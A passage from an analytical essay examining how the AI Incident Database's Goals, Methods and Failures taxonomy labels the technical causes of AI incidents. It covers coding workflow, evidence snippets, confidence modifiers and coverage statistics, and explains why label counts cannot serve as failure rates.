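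A "ruled out" level would help, but applying it everywhere would take a lot of work, because coders would have to check every failure label against every incident, including labels added later. It would take less work to record only the causes that a coder seriously considered and rejected, along with the date of coding. Readers could then tell a rejected cause from one that nobody had considered, and could work out which labels were available at the time.

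### Causes, symptoms and snippets

The snippet fields are for passages that "justify the classification". The YouTube Kids page in the AI Incident Database has a passage for the known goals, linked to "Content Recommendation" and "Content Search", that describes a disturbing imitation of the cartoon *Paw Patrol*. According to the passage, the app filters out most such videos but not all. Algorithms screen the videos and human moderators review flagged ones. The passage also says that many views came from YouTube's "up next" and "recommended" sections.

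Readers can check the labels against the passage. It supports "Content Recommendation" very well, since it explains how YouTube picks the next video from the one the viewer chose first. It supports "Content Search" less well, because it never mentions anyone searching for a video. The passage would be better evidence for "NSFW Content Detection", which is among the known goals on the older copy of the page but is not linked to this snippet. The entry does not name the source article, so a reader who wants the context has to look through the incident's 14 reports. The passage's opening sentence matches a 2017 Business Insider article.

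The same passage mentions that some disturbing videos got past the filter, but this symptom fits three failure labels equally well, so it gives a coder no reason to prefer one of them. The filter's settings might have been too lenient ("Tuning Issues"), uploaders might have changed their methods since YouTube trained the filter ("Concept Drift"), or the filter might have coped badly with unfamiliar videos ("Generalization Failure").

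A better snippet for a failure label would support one cause over the alternatives. In a 2017 response to the incident, YouTube reported a growing trend of content that "attempts to pass as family-friendly, but is clearly not". This explains part of the failure, that people disguised unsuitable videos as suitable ones, so it supports "Adversarial Data" in particular. It doesn't identify which weakness in the filter let the disguise work. Coders should also consider the source, because YouTube had an interest in blaming uploaders and its own recommendations had helped the videos to spread.

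Symptoms are still worth recording, since experts often have to start from them when inferring a cause. Other useful passages give only background, such as the remark about Arabic dialects in the Facebook mistranslation case. But the database stores all of these in the same kind of field. Marking whether a passage states the cause or the coder inferred the cause from it would save readers a lot of work.

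It would also help with quality control. Pittaras and McGregor suggest that early releases of the data could be noisy and that later, research-grade versions could require a minimum level of supporting evidence. If that minimum were a number of snippets, three passages about videos getting past the filter would count for more than one engineer's explanation of why they did.

### Comments, revisions and automated labelling

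When no report states the cause, annotators have to use the discussion comment to connect the evidence to the label. Pittaras and McGregor want them to explain why both the label and its confidence modifier fit the passages, and they can link to outside sources. Pittaras and McGregor consider comments especially important for labels that took a lot of expertise or research, because these tend to be the least certain. However, the GMF page requires comments only "if needed". It also has one comment field for each set of labels at each confidence level, so the reasons for all five potential failures at YouTube Kids would have to share a field.

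A useful comment on "Concept Drift" might be that uploaders began imitating well-known cartoons only after YouTube had trained its filter, so a familiar character no longer meant a video was safe. A sceptical reader could then challenge a specific step, for example by finding imitation cartoons from before the filter existed, instead of only disagreeing with the label in general.

Comments also help editors revise labels. Paeth and colleagues envisage experts and editors repeatedly reviewing the labels and upgrading or downgrading them. If YouTube published an internal review showing that its filter worked on ordinary videos but failed on imitation cartoons, an editor could upgrade "Generalization Failure" from potential to known. If a later report cast doubt on the role of disguised videos, the editor might downgrade "Adversarial Data" from known to potential. In both cases the editor needs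 to know the reasons for the original label, since new evidence may undermine one and leave another intact.

But an editor can downgrade a known label only to "potential". If the review showed that YouTube had used a single model, "Misconfigured Aggregation" would be wrong, and the editor would have to delete it. The next coder, working from the same news articles, might well add it again. A comment explaining the deletion would prevent this, but the editor would have to put it in a field intended for the labels that remain.

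Pittaras and McGregor also thought the evidence could help automate some of the labelling. Each passage linked to a label is a training example, and with enough of them, a machine learning model could highlight promising passages in a new report and suggest labels for a coder to accept or reject. MIT has since used a language model to label the database's reports, though with different categories. The model assigns MIT's risk categories and rates the severity of each incident's harms, and the website displays a confidence for the classification.

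Labeling technical causes is harder to automate than labeling harms because reports usually describe the harm and often omit the cause. A model trained on descriptions of symptoms, each paired with a cause the coder inferred, would learn to reproduce the coders' guesses. It might do so very consistently, which people could mistake for accuracy. Developers could reduce this risk by training and testing the model separately on passages that state a cause, but someone would again have to mark those passages.

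### Recording uncertainty and reducing it

Paeth and colleagues argue that GMF "explicitly addresses epistemic uncertainty", meaning uncertainty about facts that are unavailable or unknowable. They credit this to the snippets and the coders' reasoning as well as the confidence modifiers. Both of GMF's designers co-wrote the paper, so this is partly their view of their own scheme.

GMF's separation of known and potential labels helps coders be honest. With a single list of causes, they would have to either leave out their educated guesses or present them as facts. A cautious researcher can use only the known labels, and someone looking for ideas can include the potential ones. People who want to investigate further can also see where the evidence is thin.

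Marking "Concept Drift" as potential records the coder's uncertainty about YouTube's filter but does not reduce it. A good comment can reduce a reader's uncertainty by passing on expertise the reader lacks, but the coder needs new evidence to become more certain, such as a regulator's findings or a former engineer's account. If nobody can recover the facts, the label will stay potential however often editors review it.

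The modifiers also depend on how well coders judge their own certainty, and people often overestimate their accuracy when they call something almost certain. Researchers could test the modifiers on incidents that coders had labelled from news articles alone and for which investigators later published the technical cause. If nearly all the known labels and more than half of the potential ones proved correct, readers could rely on the two modifiers. There may be few such incidents, and most would be serious accidents of the kind that regulators investigate, so the result might not apply to incidents involving a chatbot or a video app.

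## How an incident is coded, step by step

GMF's coders identify a system's goal first, then its methods, then the technical failure. News articles usually make the goal clear but not the cause of the failure. At each stage, coders can use their earlier answers, the labels of similar incidents and expert knowledge.

### The six steps

Pittaras and McGregor use six letters to describe the process. *I* is the text of the incident's reports. *G*, *M* and *F* are the goal, method and failure labels that the coder assigns. *H* is a pool of similar, already coded past incidents. *T* is the knowledge of the technical community, which includes specialists in machine learning and AI safety and can extend to fields such as cybersecurity or human-computer interaction.

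1. The coder reads the reports and picks a goal label. This depends only on *I* and should need little speculation.
2. The coder searches the database for coded incidents with the same goal. These form the pool *H*, and their method labels suggest how similar systems worked.
3. The coder gathers expert knowledge (*T*) about the incident and the ones in the pool.
4. The coder infers the methods (*M*) from the reports, the goal, the method labels in the pool and the expert knowledge. If a report names the technique, there is nothing to infer.
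5. The coder searches the database again, this time by method, and updates the pool.
6. The coder infers the failure causes (*F*) from the reports, the goal, the methods, the failure labels in the pool and the expert knowledge.

Pittaras and McGregor write the fourth step as *M* | *I*, *G*, *M<sub>H</sub>*, *T*, where *M<sub>H</sub>* stands for the method labels in the pool. The vertical bar means "given", as in probability theory, but here the notation just lists what the coder should take into account.

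Step 5 is unclear about how the coder should update the pool. The coder may be meant to keep only the incidents that share both the goal and the method, which might leave two or three for a translation system built on a neural network. Or the coder may be meant to add every incident with the same method, which would bring in face recognition systems and self-driving cars whose failures have little to do with translation. The caption to the paper's diagram mentions past incidents with "similar system goals and methods", which slightly favours the narrower reading.

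Both searches find only incidents that already have GMF labels, so they may find nothing for a rare goal. Coders can also look for precedents on each incident's page, where the AI Incident Database lists similar incidents that an AI tool has picked out and invites readers to flag unrelated ones.

### Marking passages and attaching labels

The six steps set the order in which coders fill in the three sets of labels, and coders also follow a routine for recording each label. They start by reading the reports and marking useful passages, such as those that contain technical terms or describe the system's use, its specifications or the harm. They can comment on a passage to explain a term or link to an outside source. Then they choose, create or modify a label and link it to at least one passage that reasonably supports it. They add the modifier "known" or "potential", depending on how sure they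 are, and write another comment explaining why the label and modifier fit.

Marking passages before choosing labels is a sensible precaution, because a coder who already has an explanation in mind will tend to notice the passages that support it. This works less well for failure labels, because by step 6 the coder has seen the failure labels on similar incidents and may reread the reports looking for signs of the same failures.

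The rule that every label needs a passage is also somewhat hard to apply to inferred labels. If no report mentions the technique or the fault, the coder has to link the label to a passage that supports it only indirectly.

### The mistranslated greeting

Pittaras and McGregor demonstrate the workflow on incident 72, the arrest that followed Facebook's mistranslation of "good morning". The AI Incident Database has 26 reports on it, some of which explain how the translation error led to the arrest. According to Alphr's *Man arrested because of a Facebook mistranslation* (2017), no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest, and the police found the man's photo with a bulldozer threatening because attackers had used bulldozers before. The failure labels in the worked example cover only the software, not the police's part.

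The goal label, "Translation", comes directly from the reports, which all concern an automatic translation. In the paper's diagram, a search for that goal then returns two similar incidents. In incident 59, Google Translate paired "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy". In incident 216, the Chinese messaging app WeChat translated "black foreigner" as a racial slur.

For step 3, the diagram lists four topics on which experts could help. Two are how translation systems represent text and how their models are built. The other two are known problems: biases in machine learning systems, and "low-resource" languages, for which developers have little text to train on.

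The authors assign two method labels, "Neural Network" and "Distributional Learning". The first is nearly explicit in the press coverage. Alphr reported that Facebook had announced a shift to neural machine translation in August 2017, two months before the arrest. The new software used both convolutional and recurrent networks; the latter read a sentence in order and carry information forward from earlier words. According to Fortune (2017), Facebook had previously used a mix of technologies, including phrase-based translation, which breaks a sentence into phrases. "Neural Network" is therefore almost certainly right, as long as the switch covered the languages involved.

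The term "Distributional Learning" does not appear in the passages in the diagram. If it refers to learning word meanings from context, experts would expect it of practically any neural translation system, so the label is a safe inference but would not distinguish this system from its competitors.

Pittaras and McGregor left some details out of the diagram to keep it readable, and the second search seems to be one of them. The last step assigns the failure labels "Limited Training Data" and "Distributional Bias", for which the evidence is much weaker. The passage most relevant to the cause says that Arabic's many dialects make it hard for software to translate. It matches a sentence in Privacy International's *Facebook auto-translation AI error results in Palestinian man's arrest* (2017), a one-paragraph summary by a campaign group. The sentence is about Arabic in general, and Privacy International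 did not identify the man's dialect or claim that Facebook had too little text in that dialect.

Other reports suggest different explanations. Alphr noted that, before the arrest, a Facebook engineering manager had said the company's main difficulty was informal language and slang. A shortage of informal text would also justify "Limited Training Data", but fixing that shortage would require Facebook to collect different text.

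Spelling may also have contributed to the error. The Alternative Daily's *This Man Was Arrested For Posting 'Good Morning' On Facebook* (2017) reports that Arabic speakers told the Israeli newspaper Haaretz that the transliteration Facebook used was not a real Arabic word but could look like the verb "to hurt". In *"Good morning" considered dangerous*, a writer at the linguistics blog Language Log found this description of the mistake puzzling. According to Alphr, one letter separates the Arabic for "good morning to you all" from the Hebrew for "attack them". That can't be quite right, since the two languages use different alphabets, and the original source probably meant two similar Arabic words. If so, the software may have mistaken an unusual greeting for a misspelling of a more common word. More training text or better handling of spelling might have prevented this.

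The software may also have translated the Arabic into English and then the English into Hebrew, so that a single error appeared in both languages. Facebook's apology did not rule out any of these explanations. On this evidence, both failure labels should be marked "potential" at most.

The two similar incidents probably supported "Distributional Bias" more than "Limited Training Data". Google's and WeChat's systems seem to have picked up prejudiced associations from their training text, and neither case obviously involves a shortage of text. A similar bias could have caused the mistranslation of the man's greeting if Facebook's software had learned its Arabic largely from news about conflict, though this is speculation. A coder could also justify "Distributional Bias" without the similar incidents, as a consequence of the shortage of text.

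The GMF record on the incident's AI Incident Database page contains some of this reasoning, but in the comment on the goal. The coder linked two passages to the goal "Translation". One is about Facebook making about 4.5 billion translations a day, which supports the goal very well. The other is the sentence about dialects. The coder commented that the dialect was "presumably" not represented well enough in the training data. This explains the failure, so it belongs with the failure labels. The coder of the Ningbo jaywalking camera incident made the same mistake.

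### How doubt about the method carries over

A coder who infers a failure from a method can't be surer of the failure than the method allows. GMF itself assigns no numbers, but invented ones show the effect. Suppose a method is 60% likely, and the failure is 90% likely if the system used that method and 30% likely if it did not. The overall probability of the failure is then:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54 + 0.12 = 0.66

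A coder who assumed the method was correct would be 90% sure of the failure and might mark it as known. Including the uncertainty about the method lowers that confidence to 66%, so the failure is clearly only potential.

How much this matters depends on how closely the failure is tied to the method. If the failure in this example were 80% likely even without the method, its overall probability would be 86%, and the doubt about the method would hardly matter. The mistranslated greeting is probably such a case. Phrase-based translation also learns from examples, so a lack of text in the man's dialect would have caused trouble for the old software as well as the new. "Limited Training Data" could therefore be correct even if the coder was wrong about "Neural Network". "Misconfigured Aggregation", one of the potential failures at YouTube Kids, is tied much more closely to the method because it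 requires a system that combines several models.

The workflow lets coders mark a method as potential and then mark a failure that depends on it as known, and the label fields do not show the dependence. It would be enough for coders to note in the comment whether the failure label would still apply if the method turned out to be different. Banning known failures whenever the method is only potential would be too strict, since some failures are likely with any method.

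A coder can also reason from the failure to the method. If the company in the invented example confirmed the failure, the probability of the method would rise from 60% to about 82% (0.54 divided by 0.66). A coder who learns something new about the failure should therefore reconsider the method. The six steps don't include this return to an earlier label, although labels can be corrected later.

### When coders copy earlier guesses

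Suppose a coder guesses that a translation system failed because of limited training data. The next coder with a translation incident finds that label in the pool, thinks it plausible and uses it too, which gives a third coder two precedents. After ten such incidents, the database appears to show that translation systems regularly fail for lack of data, but all ten labels may derive from the first coder's guess.

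Another example with invented numbers shows how misleading this can be. Suppose translation failures usually have one of two causes, both look equally likely at first, and a coder working alone picks the right one 70% of the time. If three coders independently pick the same cause, there is about a 93% chance that they are right. If the second and third simply follow the first, the chance stays at 70%, but the labels look the same.

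Earlier guesses can influence later coding at several points in the workflow, so the reports, the pool and the experts are not independent sources of evidence. In step 3, the experts consider the incident together with the pool, so their opinions may already reflect the pool's labels. In step 4, the coder infers the method partly from the pool, and in step 5 uses that method to search for more incidents. If the method is wrong, the search will return the wrong precedents, and their failure labels will seem to support a wrong cause.

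News coverage has the same weakness. The Alternative Daily and Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates 'Good Morning' as 'Attack Them'* both relied on Haaretz for much of their accounts of incident 72, and Privacy International's summary links to the Haaretz article. The 26 reports therefore include far fewer than 26 independent accounts.

Pittaras and McGregor also planned to show new annotators the labels that people with other expertise had already assigned. They hoped this would encourage a more complete view of each incident. Sharing labels might well add explanations that a lone coder would miss, but it would also make agreement between coders less informative.

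Precedents can also go out of date. A Facebook translation incident in early 2017 could have involved phrase-based software, while one that October probably involved a neural network, even though the product and its purpose were the same. A coder who searches by goal will find both. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that a list of techniques drawn up before the transformer would now put most incidents under "other". GMF's coders can avoid this by adding labels, but they will still find mostly old techniques when they search a pool full of old incidents.

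Even so, ignoring past incidents would often be worse. Developers who build the same kind of product at about the same time tend to use similar techniques, so past incidents give the coder a starting point when the reports contain almost no technical detail. If the reports on eight of ten earlier translation incidents named a neural network, the coder could reasonably list one as a potential method for the eleventh.

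That example works because journalists, with information from the companies, had named the method in those eight cases. Copying does the most damage when the precedents are themselves guesses. Coders can reduce the risk by giving most weight to known labels and checking whether the linked passages state the method or the cause. This takes longer than reading the labels, and it may leave very few precedents for failure causes.

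The comments are meant to be the other safeguard, since they should show the coder's reasoning. The comment on incident 72 partly does this, because "presumably" marks the shortage of dialect text as an inference. But it doesn't mention either of the similar incidents, so readers can't tell how much those incidents influenced the labels. Adding "based partly on incidents 59 and 216" would have been enough.

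Precedents are also better at suggesting ordinary causes than unusual ones. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives an example of a cause that could be found only with fuller information: a company's instructions led the people rating its model's answers to give biased feedback, which the company then used in training. A coder with only news articles and earlier labels would be unlikely to think of this, and at best might choose something like "Distributional Bias". The paper also warns that, without enough context, two car crashes with quite different triggers could be coded under the same technical cause.

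### The coders and the plan for a crowd

This kind of inference takes expertise. Pittaras and McGregor describe the first coders as PhD-level researchers and engineers in machine learning and AI safety, but do not say how many there were. These coders probably also made up most of the "technical community" in step 3, since they took only 20 to 30 minutes to code an incident that required new labels, which left little time to consult anyone else.

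All of them approached the incidents as machine learning engineers. The two authors saw this as a limitation, because incidents usually have several kinds of cause. They wanted to bring in people who knew about philosophy, ethics, governance and human factors.

Pittaras and McGregor also wanted a crowd of volunteers to help apply GMF to the whole database. They would open the coding tool to small selected groups first and to larger ones later. Moderators would remove spam and check that the passages supported the labels, and contributors would earn trust as they do on a wiki. The tool would highlight text and recommend labels to speed up the work. For the later, research-grade version of the data, they suggested requiring a minimum number of annotators, a minimum level of agreement and enough supporting evidence.

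Crowdsourcing would have made the copying of recommended labels harder to control. People with less expertise have more reason to accept a recommendation, and if several accept the same one, their agreement could help a weak label pass the quality check.

The project seems to have carried out only part of this plan. The taxonomy is on the database's website, with instructions for annotators and filters for searching by label. But Paeth and colleagues, who counted 188 coded incidents in 2024, did not report a crowd of volunteers or a research-grade release. In 2026, the database's GMF page still listed only Pittaras as maintainer and McGregor as contributor, below a notice that details of the people involved "will appear here". Some outsiders may have helped without credit, but large-scale crowd coding probably never happened.

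Sidhu and colleagues found in July 2026 that none of the database's taxonomies, including GMF, had been applied to all of its incidents. Krawczyk and colleagues observe that most reports have only basic information attached and that the taxonomies remain underused.

The AI Incident Database's later policy on new taxonomies, the *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025), is closer to the original arrangement with expert coders than to an open crowd. Under this policy, the people or organisations who classify incidents should have established expertise in a field such as AI safety or reliability. The policy also favours taxonomies that their creators have already applied to all the relevant incidents and will continue to apply to new ones.

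To classify incidents in bulk, the project instead used the language-model tool that assigns MIT's risk categories. Mylius built it on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which classifies each incident and then rates the severity of the harm in a separate request. The tool stores a short justification for every decision, much as GMF's coders are meant to do in their comments. In spot checks, Mylius found that roughly 20% of incidents may have a severity rating that differs from a human's by one or two points. The tool does not assign GMF's technical causes, so it has not extended GMF to more incidents.

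## What the coded incidents show

### Coverage

Only a minority of the database's incidents have GMF labels, and the share has probably fallen since 2024. Pittaras and McGregor had coded 41 incidents by November 2022. Paeth and colleagues counted 188 coded incidents in September 2024, about a quarter of the more than 750 then in the database. By March 2026 the database held 1,366 incidents, according to Krawczyk and colleagues. GMF's coders would have had to label about 150 more incidents to keep a quarter of the database covered, and there is no sign that they did.

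| Date | Incidents with GMF labels | Incidents in the database | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 41 | about 331 | 12.4% |
| September 2024 | 188 | more than 750 | about 25% |
| March 2026 | 188, if coding had stopped | 1,366 | about 14% |

The figure of 331 comes from dividing 41 by the 12.40% in the paper's table. The preprint's text gives the share as about 10%, which would mean roughly 410 incidents, so Pittaras and McGregor may have used two different counts of a growing database. In the published version, they changed the text to about 12% but did not change any numbers in the table.

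Nobody seems to have published a total for coded incidents since 2024. The AI Incident Database's GMF page gives counts only for the most common labels. At least 96 incidents must have been coded, because 74 have "Visual Object Detection" as a known method and another 22 have it as a potential one. Any coding after September 2024 would raise the figure in the last row of the table, but the database has also kept growing. In November 2026 its home page featured incident 1814, and 188 is about 10% of that number.

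Coverage looks somewhat better without the incidents that GMF was not meant for. Paeth and colleagues conclude that coders need not apply it where someone misused a system that worked properly. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* displays labels assigned by a language model, which put 35% of the database's incidents under "malicious actors". Leaving those out of the March 2026 total gives about 890 incidents, and the 188 coded incidents would be 21% of that. This correction is rough because some malicious users exploit a technical fault, and GMF's coders may have labelled some of the excluded incidents.

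In the published paper, Pittaras and McGregor wrote that they were preparing to apply GMF to the whole database. By their estimates, this was feasible. At three to five minutes each, the 1,178 incidents without labels in March 2026 would take 59 to 98 hours. Even at 20 to 30 minutes each, one person could finish in 10 to 15 working weeks. Either the estimates were too optimistic or something other than time delayed the work.

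McGregor's later account suggests both. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) calls the annotation work "time consuming and speculative" and explains that a small non-profit wanted methods that needed less skilled labour. The AI Incident Database's roadmap makes each taxonomy's editor responsible for applying it, so nobody else had to take over. CSET's harm taxonomy did not have many more coded incidents, with 214 in September 2024.

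### The first 41 incidents

Pittaras and McGregor report averages of 1.20 goal labels, 2.43 method labels and 3.78 failure labels per incident in the first batch. That implies about 49 goal labels, 100 method labels and 155 failure labels, or 304 in all. The paper's table gives the known share as 48.68%, so about 148 labels were known and 156 were potential.

This nearly even split is a poor measure of uncertainty, although Pittaras and McGregor take it as a sign of how uncertain the task is, given the lack of technical information in the reports. The split depends on how many guesses a coder writes down. If one incident has a single known cause and another has five potential causes, five of the six labels (83%) are potential, but only half of the incidents have an uncertain cause.

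It would be more useful to have separate splits of known and potential labels for goals, methods and failures. The paper doesn't give these, but they can be partly worked out. If all 49 goal labels were known, roughly in line with the paper's expectations, the other 99 known labels made up 39% of the 255 method and failure labels. If a few goals were only potential, that figure would be slightly higher. So in the first batch, coders were unsure of most of what they recorded about how the systems worked and why they failed. The averages don't show whether they were surer of the methods or the failures.

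The paper calls the batch "representative" and also describes it as the first part of the database. Early entries might have represented the database fairly well in 2022, but they represent the current one badly because the mix of incidents has changed a lot.

### The most common labels

In July 2026, the AI Incident Database's GMF page showed the following incident counts. The page lists at most five labels per field.

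| Set | Known | Incidents | Potential | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Autonomous Driving | 37 | Code Generation | 1 |
| | Face Recognition | 24 | Voice Generation | 1 |
| | Chatbot | 18 | Image Tagging | 1 |
| | Content Recommendation | 16 | | |
| | Automated Content Curation | 15 | | |
| Methods | Visual Object Detection | 74 | Convolutional Neural Network | 39 |
| | Image Segmentation | 50 | Transformer | 33 |
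| | Convolutional Neural Network | 47 | Regression | 24 |
| | Face Detection | 36 | Visual Object Detection | 22 |
| | Distributional Learning | 26 | Conditional Logic | 20 |
| Failures | Generalization Failure | 68 | Limited Dataset | 26 |
| | Unsafe Exposure or Access | 47 | Distributional Bias | 25 |
| | Lack of Transparency | 42 | Generalization Failure | 24 |
| | Distributional Bias | 39 | Incomplete Data Attribute Capture | 20 |
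| | Misinformation Generation Hazard | 36 | Underfitting | 15 |

Systems that process images dominate the coded incidents. If there are still 188 coded incidents, about half have "Visual Object Detection" as a known or potential method, and a fifth involve autonomous driving.

An incident can have several labels from each set, so the counts are not shares of a whole. The counts for the five most common known methods add up to 233, more than the 188 incidents that Paeth and colleagues counted.

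Richards and colleagues wrote in 2025 that experts had not given any incidents speculative labels. That seems to conflict with these lists, where the five most common potential failures alone account for 110 labels.

### Does certainty fall from goals to failures?

In the lists above, 110 of 113 goal labels are known (97%), compared with 233 of 371 method labels (63%) and 232 of 342 failure labels (68%). The high share for goals fits the abstract of Pittaras and McGregor's paper, which describes goals as "nearly always known", methods as "knowable in many cases" and failures as "subject to expert analysis". Coders seem to be slightly surer of why systems failed than of how they worked, although the abstract's wording suggests the opposite.

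The lists leave out every label below fifth place, which matters much more for some sets than for others but hardly matters for goals. The list of potential goals has only three entries, so it is presumably complete, and the missing goal labels are all known ones. The true known share for goals must therefore be at least 97%.

The missing failure labels could change the result completely. If the first batch's averages held for all 188 incidents, there would be about 457 method labels and 711 failure labels. The lists would then contain four-fifths of the method labels but less than half of the failure labels. The share of known labels in the full data could be anywhere from 51% to 70% for methods and from 33% to 85% for failures, depending on how many of the missing labels are known. The full data could easily follow the expected order.

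The individual labels are more informative than these totals. If a label appears in both the known and the potential top-five lists, its known share can be calculated exactly. If it appears in only one, the count for the fifth entry in the other list is the upper limit on its count there. "Lack of Transparency", for example, is not among the top five potential failures, so at most 15 incidents can have it as a potential label.

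| Failure label | Known | Potential | Known share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe Exposure or Access | 47 | 15 at most | 76% or more |
| Lack of Transparency | 42 | 15 at most | 74% or more |
| Generalization Failure | 68 | 24 | 74% |
| Misinformation Generation Hazard | 36 | 15 at most | 71% or more |
| Distributional Bias | 39 | 25 | 61% |
| Underfitting | 36 at most | 15 | 71% or less |
| Incomplete Data Attribute Capture | 36 at most | 20 | 64% or less |
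| Limited Dataset | 36 at most | 26 | 58% or less |

The labels with high known shares are mostly ones that a coder can identify from a news report. If a company released a chatbot that strangers taught to post racist messages, a coder could apply "Unsafe Exposure or Access" from the reports alone. The last three labels in the table concern training data and the fit of the model, which outsiders rarely see. The failure labels cover different kinds of things, and the kinds that outsiders can see raise the known share.

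"Generalization Failure" is also partly visible in an incident, and the label is so broad that applying it is nearly always safe. When a car that normally recognises pedestrians hits one, a coder can be fairly sure that the system handled a new case badly, without knowing why.

Among methods, "Visual Object Detection" is labeled known in 77% of the incidents that have it, but "Convolutional Neural Network" in only 55%, because outsiders can infer the task more easily than the type of model. "Transformer" is labeled potential in 33 incidents and known in at most 26, so it is a guess more often than not.

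Counting only the listed labels that describe something hidden inside the system restores the expected order. For methods, this means dropping object detection, segmentation and face detection, which leaves 73 known labels out of 189, or 39%. For failures, it means keeping only distributional bias and the three labels about data and fit, which leaves 39 out of 125, or 31%. This is suggestive at best, because the labels were sorted after the counts were known, and someone else might sort them differently.

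Coders may also be too confident about failures. With "Lack of Transparency", it is much easier to establish that a company did not explain its system than to show that this contributed to the failure. Coders may also have copied "known" labels from similar incidents. In the lists, 65% of method and failure labels together are known, compared with about 39% in the first batch. Some of that gap must come from the missing labels, since guesses probably spread over more labels than certainties do. But later coders may also have been readier to mark labels as known, or may have picked incidents with better reports.

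Kornilova and colleagues' remark about speculative annotation directly follows a mention of GMF's "human-determined AI system goals", so they may have meant it to cover goals too. If so, the 97% would partly reflect a habit of marking goals as known. A coder who reads that a chatbot gave someone medical advice can be certain that it was a chatbot, but can only guess whether its developer intended it for medical questions.

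### Links between goals, methods and failures

Separate counts for each label show little about which failures tend to occur with a given task or technique, but they rule some things out. There are 74 known cases of "Visual Object Detection" and only 37 of "Autonomous Driving", so at least 37 of the object detection incidents did not involve a system labelled as driving. Only 24 incidents involved face recognition, so at least 13 of the object detection incidents had neither goal. At least 31 "Generalization Failure" incidents were also outside driving.

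The counts do not show how often the codes occur together. If there are 188 coded incidents, the 74 with object detection and the 68 with generalization failure could overlap almost entirely or not at all.

Anyone can count how often the labels overlap, because the database offers a complete download and, according to its *Apps and Summaries* page, a view of all its classifications. No study seems to have used this data to examine GMF's links. The calculation would be simple. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of the 37 driving incidents had "Generalization Failure" as a known label, and 38 of the other 151 did. The label would then apply to 81% of driving incidents and 25% of the rest, which is a strong association.

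Such an association might still come from coders copying the failure labels of earlier driving incidents. One could check this by repeating the calculation using only failure labels whose snippets state the cause, but so few incidents have such labels that the result would probably be too noisy to be of much use.

Almost any combination of goal, method and failure has too few incidents to compare reliably. For example, "Content Recommendation" is a known goal in 16 incidents. Dividing them among several methods and a dozen failures leaves most combinations with one incident or none, so a developer could learn more by reading all 16 than by comparing the counts.

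### Why the counts are not failure rates

Pittaras and McGregor hoped that filtering incidents by method would reveal trends in how widely people use different technologies, and that GMF would help policymakers regulate "the most damaging systems". The counts cannot support either use. The number of coded incidents with a given label is roughly a product of five quantities:

count = *N* × *r* × *p* × *c* × *l*

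Here *N* is the number of systems in use, *r* is the number of harmful failures of that type per system, *p* is the chance that such a failure reaches the press and then the database, *c* is the chance that a GMF coder labels the incident, and *l* is the chance that the coder picks this label. A regulator wants to know *r*, and perhaps *N* × *r*, but the database records only the product of all five.

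Kornilova and colleagues acknowledge that the database leans towards events that attracted media or academic attention. This could distort a comparison between the 37 incidents with autonomous driving and the 16 with content recommendation. If journalists were ten times as likely to report a harmful driving failure as a harmful recommendation, and everything else were equal, harmful recommendations would be more than four times as common as harmful driving failures. The factor of ten is invented, but a large difference is plausible because a crash happens in public and the police attend it, while someone whom a video site gradually steers towards extremist material may never notice.

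The editors' interests also affect *p*. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes how reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo led him to search local coverage, working backwards in time. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026 came from Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton cautions that such clusters partly reflect what the editors researched and do not measure how often harms occur. The same batch has a cluster of incidents involving autonomous vehicles. If GMF's coders ever reach it, "Autonomous Driving" will extend its lead even if such incidents have not become more frequent.

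The unit of counting also varies. The database treats the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused many families of fraud partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, as one incident. Paeth and colleagues point out that one could also count the harm to each family separately. Some Tesla crashes have their own entries, but one entry covers an official investigation prompted by more than a dozen fatal accidents. Each entry adds one to a label's count, regardless of how many people were harmed.

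Trends over time are even harder to get from the labels. Editors add many incidents to the database long after they happened. The mid-2026 batch, for example, includes an earthquake warning system that underestimated an earthquake in Turkey in February 2023. Incident numbers therefore don't follow the order of events, and counts for recent years keep rising as editors catch up. Also, coders labelled at least 188 incidents that were already in the database by September 2024, and perhaps very few after that. A chart of GMF labels by year would probably show a sharp drop in AI failures of every kind around 2024 because the coding slowed down.

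The mix of incidents has moved away from what GMF's lists show, so the lists heavily overrepresent cars and face recognition as a picture of current AI failures. MIT attributes 57% of the incidents from 2025 to malicious actors, compared with 35% overall. In Atherton's batch, 27 incidents were scams and impersonations and 25 were political influence operations. Only 18 involved physical systems, including delivery robots and an unmanned boat as well as cars. Face recognition has been a leading GMF goal, but Atherton's group for public-sector power and civil rights, where such cases appear, has just 8 incidents.

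All of these problems affect comparisons between techniques. "Convolutional Neural Network" is a known or potential method in 86 incidents, while "Transformer" is one in at most 59. These counts don't show that transformers are safer, because convolutional networks were standard in cameras and cars, which supplied many of the early incidents, whereas most chatbots, which run on transformers, arrived later. Krawczyk and colleagues cite a study of 89 attack scenarios, taken from the AIID and another collection, which found convolutional networks among the most attacked models. That result needs the same caution, since a widely used and studied technique will have more recorded attacks even if it is no weaker than others.

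The counts can support the more modest conclusion that certain problems have occurred in real use, often many times. Even if a third of the 68 known generalization failures were miscoded, about 45 would remain, which is plenty for a developer who wants examples to test against. The counts also show which parts of GMF have enough incidents to be worth studying.

### Finding incidents by label

Most people will use GMF's labels to find incidents, which doesn't require the counts to be representative. In the database's search tool, a user opens the "Classifications" tab, looks up a GMF field and clicks a value. Known and potential labels are in separate fields, so a thorough search covers both. Searching only the known methods for convolutional networks would miss 39 of the 86 incidents.

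The project also used the labels to build a more ambitious tool, Risk Checklists. As Paeth and colleagues described it in 2024, a user entered a system's likely goals, methods and failures, and the tool returned past incidents that illustrated the system's risks.

The Risk Checklists feature has probably closed. The menu on the AI Incident Database's *Contact and Follow* page still linked to it in June 2026, but by July the link was gone from the site's menu. The missing link is weak evidence on its own, because the submission leaderboard lost its link too and still exists. But the site's list of apps and summaries includes the leaderboard and omits Risk Checklists. The list also includes charts for CSET's taxonomy but none for GMF.

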